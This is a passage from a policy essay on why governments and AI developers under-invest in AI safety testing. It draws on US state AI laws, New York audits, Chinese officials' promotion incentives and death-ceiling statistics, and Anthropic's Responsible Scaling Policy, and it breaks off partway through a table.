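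Voters seem especially likely to have this kind of doubt about AI testing. If a governor asks for $50m for a testing laboratory, few voters can judge whether the state needs it or whether the money would mainly benefit consultants. A credible outside report on the test results, unlike longer terms of office, might help them decide.

*The Problem of Prevention* (Benoît and Dubra, 2007) argues that when people understand a risk poorly, good experiences may lead them to underestimate it and take too few precautions. For example, a state that has used an untested benefits system for five years without a scandal may conclude that it is safe.

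### Voters who say they want prevention

Voters may value prevention, despite claims that they don't. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023 for *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*. In the first survey, 69 per cent wanted the government to prioritise prevention over relief, and 20 per cent wanted the reverse. Majorities favoured prevention even among Republicans and people who distrusted the government.

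The researchers also asked people how likely they were to vote for an imaginary governor seeking re-election. Each person judged four versions, in which the governor did or did not increase spending on prevention or relief. Any increase came with higher taxes and cuts to other programmes. Spending more on prevention raised the governor's support 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief did. The share who would "definitely" vote for the governor rose by 9.9 percentage points with more spending on prevention and by 1.5 with more on relief.

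Respondents may have given answers that made them sound responsible, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at real votes. They found 11 general-election referendums on disaster preparedness that state legislatures had put to voters since 1990. Voters approved nine of them (82 per cent), compared with 75 per cent of such referendums on all subjects. But with only 11 measures, one more failure would have lowered the rate to 73 per cent.

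Both studies may be right, because the survey told people exactly what the governor had spent, while actual voters may hear nothing about a flood defence that works. Politicians may also misjudge what voters want. Gilens and colleagues cite research in which state legislators wrongly believed their constituents cared more about relief than prevention.

Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026) reports that Short, one of the three researchers, has urged state and local officials to invest more in prevention, but with conditions. The spending must not be wasteful, it should have support from both parties, and officials have to explain why it is needed. A governor who meets these conditions goes some way towards overcoming the distrust in Gailmard and Patty's model.

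None of this research was about AI. If its lessons apply to AI, a state that wants voters to support safety checks should tell them what the checks have found.

### What states gain soon and what they spend

A state can collect tax revenue from AI within one term of office. California taxes gains on shares as ordinary income, at a top rate of 13.3 per cent. If Anthropic's seven co-founders all lived there and sold a tenth of their holdings at the listing price, they would receive about $15bn and the state would collect about $2bn. A rule that lowered the company's share price could reduce that revenue before the next election.

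Data centres also bring their benefits early. Virginia's legislative auditors reported in 2024 that a typical large data centre employed about 1,500 workers at the peak of construction but only about 50 once it opened. A governor who attracts one can therefore point to most of the jobs during construction, leaving a successor to explain the later drop in employment.

The AI industry also funds election campaigns. Leading the Future, a political group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, started in 2025 with more than $100m. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who sponsored the state's AI safety law. Anthropic, by contrast, gave $20m in 2026 to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

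States' spending on their own checks is much harder to find, because enforcement usually belongs to a larger department. Colorado's new AI law leaves enforcement entirely to the attorney general, who can seek penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. The power to fine companies costs the state very little until it hires investigators.

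New York City has budgeted six posts for a new Office of Algorithmic Accountability, which will assess the tools that city agencies use, according to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). If each post costs $150,000 a year, the total is $900,000, less than 0.001 per cent of the city's budget of more than $110bn. The city was supposed to create the office by June 2026. In July, City Hall said work on it was moving ahead, but by late August it had announced nothing further.

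Small budgets like this one don't prove that elections are the cause. A city government that plans for the long term might also start with six people if it had never run such an office and didn't know what they would find.

### Three laws and their starting dates

The history of three state laws gives a better view of what politicians were willing to trade away.

California's SB 1047 would have covered models that cost more than $100m to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, be able to shut the models down and, from 2026, hire an independent auditor every year. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, weakened it on its way through the legislature by dropping a proposed state agency for frontier models and limiting the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it anyway in September 2024. He argued that it ignored smaller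 models, which might be just as dangerous, and could give the public false confidence.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a milder bill by the same senator. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks, describe their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new model, and report serious incidents to the state. The law does not require them to run any particular test. An earlier draft required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote. The maximum fine is $1m per violation, about 16 minutes of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026.

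New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version would have barred developers from releasing a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10m for a first violation and $30m for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. The amendments cut the maximum fines to $1m and $3m and created an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

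Colorado's AI Act of 2024 dealt with a different danger, discrimination by AI systems that help decide matters such as who gets a job or a loan. It never took effect. On 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which starts on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* shows that the new law drops the old one's requirements for impact assessments and risk-management programmes. Companies still have to keep records and tell people when such a system materially influences a decision about them.

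If politicians wanted to keep voters from seeing the costs of these laws before the November 2026 elections, they would have moved the start dates past the elections.

| Law | First planned start | Final start | Could the governor who signed it seek re-election in 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | January 2026 | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | About March 2026 (90 days after signing) | January 2027 | Yes |
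| Colorado's AI Act and its replacement | February 2026 | January 2027 | No |

New York fits this explanation best because Hochul was running for reelection and the amendments moved the law's start date from before the election to after it. But the law's costs fall on a few large developers, and most voters would hardly have noticed them by November. If the delay helped Hochul, it probably did so by avoiding a fight with the companies and their donors during the campaign.

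Colorado fits less well. Polis could not run again, although many legislators could. Legislators had also postponed the original law once before, but only from February to 30 June 2026 (Lowenstein Sandler, *Colorado's AI Landscape*), which was still four months before the election. California's law took effect in an election year without any delay. State laws also commonly start on 1 January, so the dates alone are weak evidence.

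Colorado's retreat has other explanations. Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) attributes it to scrutiny of the old law by the federal government and Polis. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* describes several years of negotiations, in which many in the technology industry warned that the old law would make companies avoid the state. The replacement had broad support from both parties, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, so neither party had much reason to fear attacks from the other over the change.

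The duties that legislators removed are better evidence of their motives than the dates. California's legislators removed the audits planned for 2030, New York's removed the ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, and Colorado's removed impact assessments. Politicians who cared only about the next election could have postponed these duties until after it. Abolishing them makes more sense for politicians who doubt that the checks work or who expect companies to leave, which would still be a worry in ten years. In Colorado at least, competition between states seems to have mattered more than the election date.

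### States and cities as users of AI

Governments have fewer excuses for not testing the AI they use themselves, because a police force or a school system can't move to another state to avoid a test. But their record is poor, according to several audits by Tom DiNapoli, the New York State comptroller.

In 2023 State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli found "incomplete and ad hoc approaches" to AI governance in New York City, after his auditors examined a sample of agencies that included the police and the child welfare service. Three years later, the auditors found that the city had only partly carried out their recommendations. It had issued preliminary guidance on generative AI and begun to assess the risks of its tools, but it still had no complete list of the AI tools its agencies used. City & State reports that some of the risk assessments were voluntary. The city replied that its latest annual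 report had listed a record number of tools.

Another DiNapoli audit found that the state's own agencies were largely left to regulate their own use of AI (Werner, 2025, *DiNapoli Audit Warns of Gaps in AI Oversight*).

Agencies under pressure to show quick savings would probably neglect these tasks, but so would agencies that did not know how to do them. The audits provide less evidence about why the work is missing than about what is missing.

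A fourth audit examined how New York City had enforced Local Law 144 on private companies. The law requires employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor test the tools for bias every year and to publish a summary. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes it as the first law in the world to require such audits of commercial products, and points out that the audits measure only bias by race and gender. A tool can therefore pass its audit and still discriminate against older or disabled applicants.

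The city's consumer and worker protection department relied mainly on complaints to enforce the law. Complaints are a cheap way to find violations, but few would have reached the department. When the comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, 75 per cent never got through to the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Job applicants also rarely know why a company rejected them, so many would have had nothing to report.

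The department had reviewed 32 companies' published bias audits and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same documents and found at least 17. City officials had not used their own enforcement workbook or asked the city's technology office for advice, although both were available.

Weak enforcement also gives employers less reason to comply. The law allows fines of up to $1,500 per violation per day, or $45,000 for a 30-day violation. If the chance of a fine were only one in 17, the expected cost would be about $2,650, and many employers would save money by skipping the required audit. This is a rough illustration, because the 17 cases were potential violations and the audit that found them did not measure how often the city fined anyone.

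The council's passage of Local Law 144 in 2021 gave city politicians a visible achievement. The law's poor enforcement did not become widely known until the comptroller published his findings four years later. Voters could see the law long before they could tell whether it worked, which gives politicians more reason to pass such laws than to pay for inspectors.

DiNapoli is elected too, and reports that expose faults in other people's departments give him something to show voters. Elections can therefore also reward checking when the person checking is not responsible for the results.

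### What local officials know

Local politicians do not seem hostile to AI regulation. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed 524 elected county, city and township officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023. The share who agreed that the government should regulate AI rose from 56 to 74 per cent. It rose from 43 to 68 per cent among Republicans and from 75 to 84 per cent among Democrats. Seventy-two per cent supported rules to ensure that AI systems in use are safe, robust and fair, and 52 per cent supported bias audits of hiring systems.

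Only 30 per cent of respondents said they knew enough to make decisions about AI in their own jobs, while 52 per cent said they did not. Most (57 per cent) thought their local government was unlikely to make AI-related policies in the next few years.

These answers suggest that lack of knowledge is a serious obstacle, and an official with a longer term would not automatically know more. But officials give up nothing by supporting regulation in a survey. When Hatz and colleagues asked about particular policies, they asked what would be good for the country. They did not ask officials how much of their own budgets they would give up for testing or whether they feared losing votes. The answers also predate the most capable systems and the incidents of 2026, so today's officials may be more worried, better informed or both.

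### Laws passed before a disaster

States have passed AI laws, which is the strongest evidence against the simple argument that voters reward only relief. State legislators introduced 191 AI-related bills in 2023 and enacted 14, according to Hatz and colleagues, while Congress passed no comprehensive law. California and New York later adopted rules about catastrophic risks before any catastrophe had happened. Politicians would have had little reason to pass these laws if voters cared only about relief.

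SB 53 and the RAISE Act mainly require companies to write and publish documents, which costs taxpayers little and gives legislators an immediate achievement. These laws are therefore politically easier than a levee, which taxpayers have to finance years before it is useful. Paying for staff who can tell a good safety report from a bad one would be a harder test for the same legislatures. The RAISE Act has not yet taken effect, so it is too early to judge New York.

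Voters' interests can also lead a state to restrain the AI industry. Texas has worked hard to attract data centres, but it paused approvals for connecting them to the electricity grid over a cost that voters could see. This suggests that state governments do not always put investment first. It also fits the disaster research, because the cost was visible. A fault that only a safety test could reveal would be much less likely to lead to a pause.

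### Remedies for elected governments

A state can protect testing from the yearly budget by charging the companies that need it. Suppose it hires 20 evaluators for $6m a year and splits the bill evenly among six large developers. Each pays $1m, a trivial sum for companies of this size, and the governor doesn't have to take money from schools. New York's Department of Financial Services already charges banks and insurers for its supervision, so its new AI office has a precedent to follow.

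Legislators can divert fee money to other uses when the budget is tight, and an office that depends on a few companies for funding may hesitate to offend them. Setting the fee by law would be safer, because no company could then reduce it by complaining about a test. Fees also don't address developers' threats to leave the state, unless the state charges every developer that sells there, wherever it is based.

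Fixed terms would make it harder to dismiss evaluators who deliver bad news before an election. A state could appoint its chief evaluator for six years, longer than a governor's term, and allow dismissal only for misconduct. The head of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, serves for 15 years. A fixed term protects the chief evaluator's job more than the office's work, since a governor may still be able to leave half the office's posts empty.

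Independent state auditors have the best record among these remedies, at least at finding faults. The comptroller's staff found 16 more potential violations than the city did in the same 32 documents, and the city department agreed to carry out most of their recommendations. But three years after an earlier audit of the city's own AI tools, the city had only partly followed its recommendations. An auditor can embarrass an agency but usually can't give it money or force it to act. General auditors may also struggle to test a frontier model. Illinois' SB 315 and California's SB 813 and AB 1405 address this problem by giving outside evaluators or auditors a role.

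Governments can also try to make prevention more visible. In the late 1990s the federal disaster agency, FEMA, ran Project Impact, which gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1m and involved local businesses and community leaders in preparing for disasters. Healy and Malhotra found that the Democrats, who then held the presidency, gained 1.9 per cent more between 1996 and 2000 in participating counties than elsewhere. They call this only suggestive, because they could not rule out other differences between the counties. A state could similarly publish the faults its evaluators find in benefits or policing systems, along with the repairs, once publication is safe.

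Duties that start automatically would most directly prevent officials from delaying safety checks by doing nothing. Colorado's new law depends on rules that the attorney general has yet to write, and a court order had put that work on hold, according to the legal news site LawFuel. A law could instead require companies to follow a basic set of testing duties, written into the law itself, if the regulator has issued no rules by a certain date.

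A legislature can still repeal an automatic duty, as Colorado did with its first AI Act, and a court can suspend one. A distant starting date makes repeal easier, because opponents have years to organise before anyone has benefited from the law. California dropped its plan for audits in 2030 before the final vote. An automatic duty is more likely to survive if it starts soon and applies to only a few companies at first, because legislators would then have to vote in public against a check that was already finding faults.

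## What promotion rewards in Chinese provinces and cities

The Communist Party organisation one level up, not voters, decides whether to promote a Chinese mayor. It compares mayors partly on measured results such as economic growth and workplace deaths. Economists call this a promotion tournament because officials of the same rank compete for a limited number of higher posts.

Unlike voters, a provincial government can demand the same figures from every city each quarter and change what counts towards promotion. But most of the figures come from the officials it is judging.

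### Growth and promotion

Li and Zhou (2005), in *Political turnover and economic performance*, examined the careers of China's top provincial leaders from 1979 to 1995. Leaders with better economic results were more likely to be promoted and less likely to lose their posts. Average performance over a leader's tenure mattered more than performance in a single year. Leaders judged this way gain little by neglecting safety to improve one year's results, though any harm that appears after their tenure is still left to their successors.

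Growth seems to affect city leaders' promotions too. Chen (2025), in *Growth at the Margin*, scored leaders by the gap between their city's actual growth and its official target, and estimated that each extra unit raised the probability of promotion by 9 to 10 per cent. Suspiciously many cities had growth just above the target, so some leaders were probably adjusting either the economy or the statistics.

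*Meritocracy or Patronage* finds that economic performance did not improve provincial officials' chances of promotion between 1978 and 2020, while having worked with central leaders did. This conflicts with Li and Zhou's finding, perhaps partly because their data stop in 1995. Another possible reason is that growth mainly helps officials who already have a patron. If patrons matter most, an official will pay for safety checks when the patron cares about them, whatever the scoring system rewards.

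To the extent that mayors compete in a promotion tournament, it resembles the race between AI labs. A mayor who delays a growth project to run safety tests falls behind rivals who skip them, but the ranking stays the same if the province requires the tests everywhere. A province can impose such a rule on its mayors more easily than rival labs can agree on one.

As with the labs, delay would matter more than the price of the tests. If a city with an economy of 500bn yuan spent 50m yuan on testing AI, that would be 0.01 per cent of its output, and the testers' work would itself count as output.

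### What changes at 58

City leaders in China can't be promoted after the age of 57. Hu, in *GDP or Life?*, used this limit to study how workplace safety changes when leaders can no longer compete for promotion. Deaths in workplace accidents fell by 19.3 per cent after city leaders reached 58.

The fall came mainly from smaller accidents. Major accidents, which attract the press and national investigators and can ruin a leader's prospects, hardly changed. Hu attributes this to local governments easing safety rules selectively, in less hazardous industries, while their leaders still hope for promotion. Changes in the size of the economy or its mix of industries did not account for the result. Workplace safety also featured more prominently in the cities' annual government reports once mayors had lost their promotion incentives.

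Concealment is unlikely to explain the fall in recorded deaths, because a leader who can't be promoted has less reason to hide them. If leaders concealed fewer deaths from age 58, that would have pushed the recorded number up, so the real fall would be larger than 19.3 per cent. Older leaders may be more cautious for other reasons, but caution that grows with age would normally reduce deaths gradually.

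This counts against the argument that short horizons cause neglect. A leader of 58 is closer to retirement than a leader of 54, yet fewer workers die under the older leader. The promotion decision could itself have been the near date that leaders were working towards. Even so, safety improved because leaders lost a reward for growth, and a longer term of office with the same reward might have changed nothing.

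### Who inspects the mines

Officials may also neglect safety because a company pays them to, or because they run the business they are supposed to inspect. In March 1998 the central government handed management of China's key state coal mines to the provinces, and in February 2001 it took back control of safety supervision. Jia and Nie (2017), in *Decentralization, Collusion, and Coal Mine Deaths*, found that decentralisation was associated with higher death rates, and that the increase was larger where the official responsible for safety came from the province.

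An earlier draft, *Decentralization, Collusion and Coalmine Deaths* (Jia and Nie, 2011), compared provinces from 1995 to 2005 and collected the biographies of all 71 vice-governors in charge of industrial safety. During the decentralised years, coalmine death rates were about twice as high in provinces where that vice-governor was a native. Jia and Nie argue that bribery requires trust, which is easier between people with local ties. Death rates tended to be lower where production was higher, so higher output was not the cause.

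In their model, a mine can use a safe method or a cheaper, dangerous one that needs an official's permission. An official who grants it in return for a bribe risks an expected loss of

m × p × R

where p is the chance of an accident, m is the chance that superiors find out, and R is what the official's future career is worth. With invented odds of 5 per cent for an accident and 40 per cent for detection, the official loses the career one time in 50. In Nandan County, where 81 miners died in a flood in July 2001 and local officials helped the owner to cover it up, the head of the county had taken 3.21m yuan in bribes over two years. At odds of one in 50, the threat of dismissal would have outweighed that money only if the rest of the career had been worth about 160m yuan.

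A given punishment is more effective when detection is more likely. Provinces with more newspapers per person had lower death rates, though Jia and Nie call this finding very preliminary because their measure of press exposure is rough.

Personal connections seem to protect private companies too. In *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections*, Fisman and Wang (2015) studied companies listed on Chinese stock exchanges between 2008 and 2013. Companies with a former senior official among their top executives had two to three times as many workplace deaths per employee as other companies. In years without a fatal accident, the authorities also reported fewer major safety violations at connected companies. The gap in deaths was smaller in provinces that made regulators' promotion depend on safety targets. However, provinces chose whether to adopt such rules, and those with more coal mining were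 more likely to do so.

The same conflict of interest could arise with AI. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Chinese governments set up an average of 238 new venture capital funds a year between 2013 and 2018, and the 2017 national AI plan steered this kind of investment towards AI. A province may therefore own part of a company whose systems it later has to inspect.

### The rush to install DeepSeek

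DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. By early March, 72 provincial and city governments had fully deployed DeepSeek, according to a count by the think tank Zhiding (cited in Thome, 2025, *PRC Deploys DeepSeek Across Local Governments*). Beijing's city government offered businesses an "AI civil servant" to help them register and fill in forms. Guiyang, the capital of Guizhou province, used DeepSeek in a chatbot, a telephone hotline and an emergency dispatch system that can recommend first aid.

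Giving first-aid advice called for much more testing than answering questions about forms, because wrong advice could kill someone. Shenzhen's government told residents that it had tested the model rigorously before installing it, and that a professional team would be available around the clock. Thome found no widespread reports of failures in government services by late March. A few weeks without such reports is weak evidence of safety, especially as local officials had little reason to publicise their own mistakes.

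Mayors may have hurried to adopt R1 for simpler reasons than hoping to impress their superiors. R1 was free to download, so trying it cost little. The Carnegie Endowment reports that national leaders had also encouraged local governments to speed up the use of AI. According to the China Media Project, the State Council, China's cabinet, has since set a target of 70 per cent AI penetration in society and the economy within two years. A mayor who installs AI quickly under such a target is following instructions, and would probably do the same without the prospect of promotion.

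Hu's method could help separate these explanations. If cities whose leaders had passed the age limit for promotion installed DeepSeek later than others, or tested it for longer, promotion incentives would look like an important cause. If they moved just as fast, central pressure or the low price would be more likely.

### Too many computing centres

Overinvestment in computing is easier to show. After China adopted a national plan for data centres in February 2022, companies and local governments announced more than 500 new centres over about two years, and at least 150 were finished by the end of 2024. The investors included an MSG manufacturer and a textile company. Thome reports that many of the centres stood unused.

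At a conference on cities in July 2025, Xi Jinping asked whether every province had to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles. He also told officials to look at how much debt they had run up, as well as at growth and the number of big projects. Xi, who is at the top of the promotion system, was complaining about short-term thinking, since the debt falls due after the official who borrowed the money has left.

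However, an unused data centre doesn't show that a city's AI went untested, because a city could waste money on buildings and still test its AI carefully. Construction would reduce testing if it used up money or staff that would otherwise have gone to testing. That is plausible, because many local governments were so short of money after 2022 that they couldn't pay salaries, but proving it would require budgets and staffing records.

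The China Media Project goes further, arguing that in practice the economic goals of companies and provincial governments often override concerns about AI safety. This is a commentator's judgement, based partly on how provinces have treated safety in the past. The accident studies make it plausible, but they cover mines and factories, where the danger was well understood.

### What provinces require

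Some provinces do have policies on testing AI. An early count in the talk *AI Policy in China* found six provincial jurisdictions with policies on large models or more general AI, including Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong, the industry's three main centres. These policies mainly promoted development but also contained provisions on safety testing and evaluation. Shanghai's 2022 AI law, for example, is titled as a regulation to promote the AI industry, and it requires a compliance review of high-risk AI products.

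A clause on testing means little unless a government pays someone to do the work, and provinces' spending on AI safety tests is even harder to find than American states' spending. China often tries out policies locally before adopting them nationally, so a province with a good testing scheme could have influence well beyond its borders. Its leader might also earn credit for pioneering the scheme.

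National rules give provinces little to enforce. According to an interview described in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, Chinese regulation of frontier AI does not require regular red-teaming and depends mainly on researchers' ethical conduct and timely reports to the government. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* adds that Chinese authorities still concentrate on information security and on keeping politically sensitive material out of AI output. If superiors ask only about content, local officials have good reason to test whether a chatbot avoids forbidden subjects but little reason to test whether it helps people build weapons. This is the multitask problem again, with both duties called AI safety.

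Lack of knowledge is another possible cause, as it was for American local officials. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the people who know most about evaluating models in both China and the United States often have no power to regulate, while the officials with that power can't evaluate frontier models.

National policy may be changing. On 29 June 2026, a State Council meeting chaired by Premier Li Qiang called for better systems and rules for testing and certification. Trivium China, in *State Council signals AI safety testing regime* (2026), interprets this as preparation for controls on the release of models. If national inspectors did the testing, local officials would have less opportunity to protect local companies. Jia and Nie identified such protection as a danger in coal mining.

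### Death ceilings

The central government has already tried to make promotion depend on safety. In 2004, after a series of severe accidents, it gave each province a "death ceiling", a maximum number of accidental deaths for the year. It set separate ceilings for coal mining, road accidents, fires and several other categories. Exceeding a ceiling hurt officials' chances of promotion, and the *People's Daily* published each province's figures every quarter.

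Recorded deaths across all categories fell by about 45 per cent between 2005 and 2012. Fisman and Wang (2017), in *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government*, divided each province's deaths by its ceiling, so a result above 1 meant failure. In every category they examined, far more results were just below 1 than just above it.

Chance could not easily produce such a jump. In a province with a ceiling of 1,300 deaths and an expected total of 1,250 a year, 1,301 deaths would be only about 4 per cent less likely than 1,300 if deaths occurred independently. In the American Economic Association interview *Staying beneath the death ceiling* (2017), Fisman said that provincial leaders were making sure to reach 1,300 but not 1,301.

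The timing also points to manipulation. The figures were smooth in nearly every category through the end of September, and the jump appeared only in the last quarter, when officials could see how close they were to the limit. The jump was smallest for fires and for workplace accidents with three or more deaths, which are harder to hide or reclassify.

Officials could reduce the death count without forging anything. A death after a traffic accident counted towards the ceiling only if the victim died within seven days. The newspaper *Southern Weekly* reported in 2007 that this gave officials a reason to keep badly injured people alive for at least a week. The rule mattered a great deal because road deaths made up almost 80 per cent of the total. The official rate of road deaths in 2005 was about half the American rate, which is hard to believe.

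Some provinces went further and passed "no safety, no promotion" rules, which applied the same pressure to city officials. Guangdong was first, in 2005, and 20 of the 31 provincial authorities had such rules by June 2015. In the provinces that adopted them during the study period, the probability of exceeding a ceiling fell by about 10 percentage points, from an average of 19 per cent, though the estimate is statistically weak (p = 0.09).

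It is also unclear what the city officials did differently. Among provinces that met their ceilings, the rules made almost no difference to how far below the ceiling they finished. City officials may have prevented just enough deaths to meet the ceiling, or become more willing to help the province adjust its figures. Fisman and Wang say that safety may have improved, but that they cannot separate any real improvement from the manipulation. They add that lower official figures may have been enough for the central government if it mainly wanted to avoid public discontent.

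### Competing with the neighbours

Coal mining, the industry whose accidents embarrassed the government most, provides better evidence that promotion incentives can save lives. In the early 2000s, coal mines employed less than 4 per cent of China's industrial workers but accounted for more than 45 per cent of industrial deaths.

Shi and Xi, in *Race to Safety*, followed 163 coal-producing cities in 20 provinces from 2001 to 2011. They tested whether a city's deaths moved with those of the other coal cities in its province, whose leaders were competing for the same posts. In simplified form, their model is

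y = βN + controls + error

where y is the logarithm of one plus a city's deaths in a quarter, and N is the average of the same quantity for its neighbours. Their main estimates of β lie between 0.33 and 0.38. When deaths in the neighbouring cities fell by 10 per cent, a city's own deaths therefore fell by very roughly 3.5 per cent.

Cities did not respond in this way to equally close cities across a provincial border, where β was near zero. If the cause had been the coal price or new mining equipment, the border should have mattered much less. The effect was stronger between cities of similar wealth, whose leaders were the most likely rivals. It also grew after 2005, when the central government introduced harsher penalties for officials, and as a national Party Congress approached.

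Locally born leaders responded less to their neighbours' results, which fits Jia and Nie's finding about native officials. At the provincial level, Sichuan's official in charge of workplace safety spoke in 2010 of an "unfolding competition on workplace safety" after Shanxi had closed many more small mines. Sichuan then set safety targets for each of its cities.

A provincial campaign could also reduce deaths in all the province's cities at once. Shi and Xi control for this by including provincial trends, political calendars and new safety decrees. In a second version of the model, which uses the neighbours' deaths in the previous quarter, β is only about half as large, and it becomes statistically insignificant once the model controls for everything a province's cities share in each quarter. That control leaves little variation to measure, so the result doesn't refute the competition argument,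 but it leaves the size of the effect uncertain.

Shi and Xi concluded that their results were unlikely to come from cities competing to hide deaths, though some under-reporting probably took place. Among other checks, they tested whether the effect changed in the fourth quarter, when manipulation is most common.

Mayors who compete for promotion can therefore compete on safety, if their superiors care about it and can count the harm. Mayors who neglect checks when they are judged only on growth may close dangerous mines once they are also judged on deaths.

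### When one accident ends a career

In 2018 the central government made the penalty harsher. A major workplace accident, meaning one with at least three deaths, became a "one-vote veto" that disqualified the responsible officials from promotion whatever else they had achieved. Four economists, including Zhou from the Li and Zhou paper, studied the effects in 276 cities between 2015 and 2022 by comparing what each city government did in the 28 days before and after a major accident.

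Before the reform, officials tried to make up for accidents. After one, registrations of new companies rose by about 9.7 per cent and environmental penalties by about 2.8 per cent, according to *How Zero-Tolerance Accountability Rules Can Produce “Lying Flat” Officials*, a summary by SCCEI, a Stanford University research centre. Some of this was for show, since the new companies had less capital on average. But sulphur dioxide emissions from monitored factories also fell, which benefited people nearby. Young mayors with good prospects made the greatest effort.

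After the reform, these responses disappeared. A mayor whose career was already over gained nothing by approving companies faster or fining polluters.

Major accidents fell from 223 in 2017 to 39 in 2022, and SCCEI credits the reform. But the pandemic disrupted industry from 2020 to 2022, and other safety policies may have helped. Officials also had more reason than before to record three deaths as two. Part of the fall is probably real, because accidents of this size are among the hardest to conceal, but comparing two years can't show how much.

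A similar veto for AI accidents would give officials a strong reason to test systems before using them. But after the first accident it would remove their reason to repair other systems, and it would encourage them to hide faults that nobody else had noticed. A large penalty that officials could recover from, reduced for those who report a fault promptly, would keep promotion within reach and give them a reason to keep improving safety.

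### What an AI ceiling could count

A ceiling on AI accidents would be much less informative than a ceiling on deaths. In a province that expects 1,300 deaths a year, a 10 per cent reduction means 130 fewer deaths, more than three times the normal year-to-year variation if deaths occur independently. If a province expects only one serious AI accident in ten years, even a careless leader has a 67 per cent chance of a clean record over a four-year term, much like the lab that skipped its checks in the earlier example.

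Counting smaller incidents would provide more data, but the count would depend on officials reporting them. Officials could classify an AI failure as human error or an ordinary software fault, much as they could leave out a road death that occurred on the eighth day after the crash. Provinces that searched most thoroughly for incidents would also report the most, so a low ceiling on incidents would penalize them for checking.

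Officials can get test scores whenever they want them, but scores are easier to manipulate than death counts. A city could choose an easy test, give the developer the questions in advance or repeat the test until the system passed. Fisman told the AEA that anyone who sees manipulation of death counts should be "really worried about something that is more prone to manipulation."

A single score can also hide a weakness. In May 2026 *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the Chinese AI safety organisation Concordia AI, reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. If promotion depended on the average of the two, officials could meet their target by improving only the safeguards against misuse.

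Targets based on the previous year's results would also give cities a reason to delay fixing AI systems. Each province's death ceiling closely followed its deaths in the previous year, so a good result led to a stricter limit. Fisman and Wang found no sign that officials inflated deaths to avoid this, but deaths are difficult to invent. A city could much more easily leave a few known faults in an AI system until the next year, so that it could report an improvement then.

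The central government could instead measure how well cities check AI systems. National evaluators could plant 20 known faults in copies of the systems a city is about to install and count how many the city's testers find. A team that detects 80 per cent of such faults would find about 16, and one that detects 40 per cent would find about 8. Chance would usually change either result by only about 2, so the central government would learn more from a single exercise than from years of waiting for accidents.

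Officials would try to learn in advance where the faults were, so the evaluators would have to come from outside the province and change the faults each time. The exercise would also not show whether a mayor delays a system after the testers find something wrong. To find that out, the evaluators would have to return later and check whether the city had repaired the faults before using the system.

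Awarding points for each fault found and repaired, without a pass mark, would weaken the incentive that produced the jump at the death ceilings, where an official with 1,301 deaths could save a promotion by removing one from the record. On a sliding scale, hiding one more failure would gain an official little, though an official who could easily hide many would still do so.

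## Rules a developer sets for itself

AI developers write most of their own safety rules, unlike Chinese mayors, whose superiors set the rules for promotion. A developer that expects to be in a hurry later can decide now what it will require of its next model. Such a rule is a commitment device if breaking it during the rush would harm the developer.

Ulysses is the usual example of someone who binds himself in advance. He wanted to hear the Sirens without steering towards them, so he had his crew tie him to the mast and ignore any order to release him. The ropes held because the crew controlled them. To judge how firmly a company's rule for itself holds, we need to know who can change it, who can see a breach, and what the company loses by breaking it.

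Suppose skipping a check would save a developer $100m, and a scandal over a broken rule would cost it $1bn (the figures are invented). If outsiders have a 5 per cent chance of noticing, a quiet breach costs only $50m on average, so it pays. At 20 per cent the average cost is $200m, and it no longer pays. But if the developer can openly change the rule and lose only $60m in damaged trust, it will do that instead. A rule therefore holds only if

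G < qL and G < K

where G is the gain from escaping the rule, q is the chance that others notice a quiet breach, L is the loss if they do, and K is the cost of changing the rule openly.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, setting out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level required. The original policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company's models advance faster than its safeguards, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

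Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that general pledge. It separates the measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of what its rivals do from those it recommends for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to alone. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the company did not lower any of its existing safeguards.

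A narrower promise to delay remains for "highly capable" models, those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost or dramatically speed up AI progress.

| Situation when Anthropic has such a model, or soon will | What it promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no rival will soon have one | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
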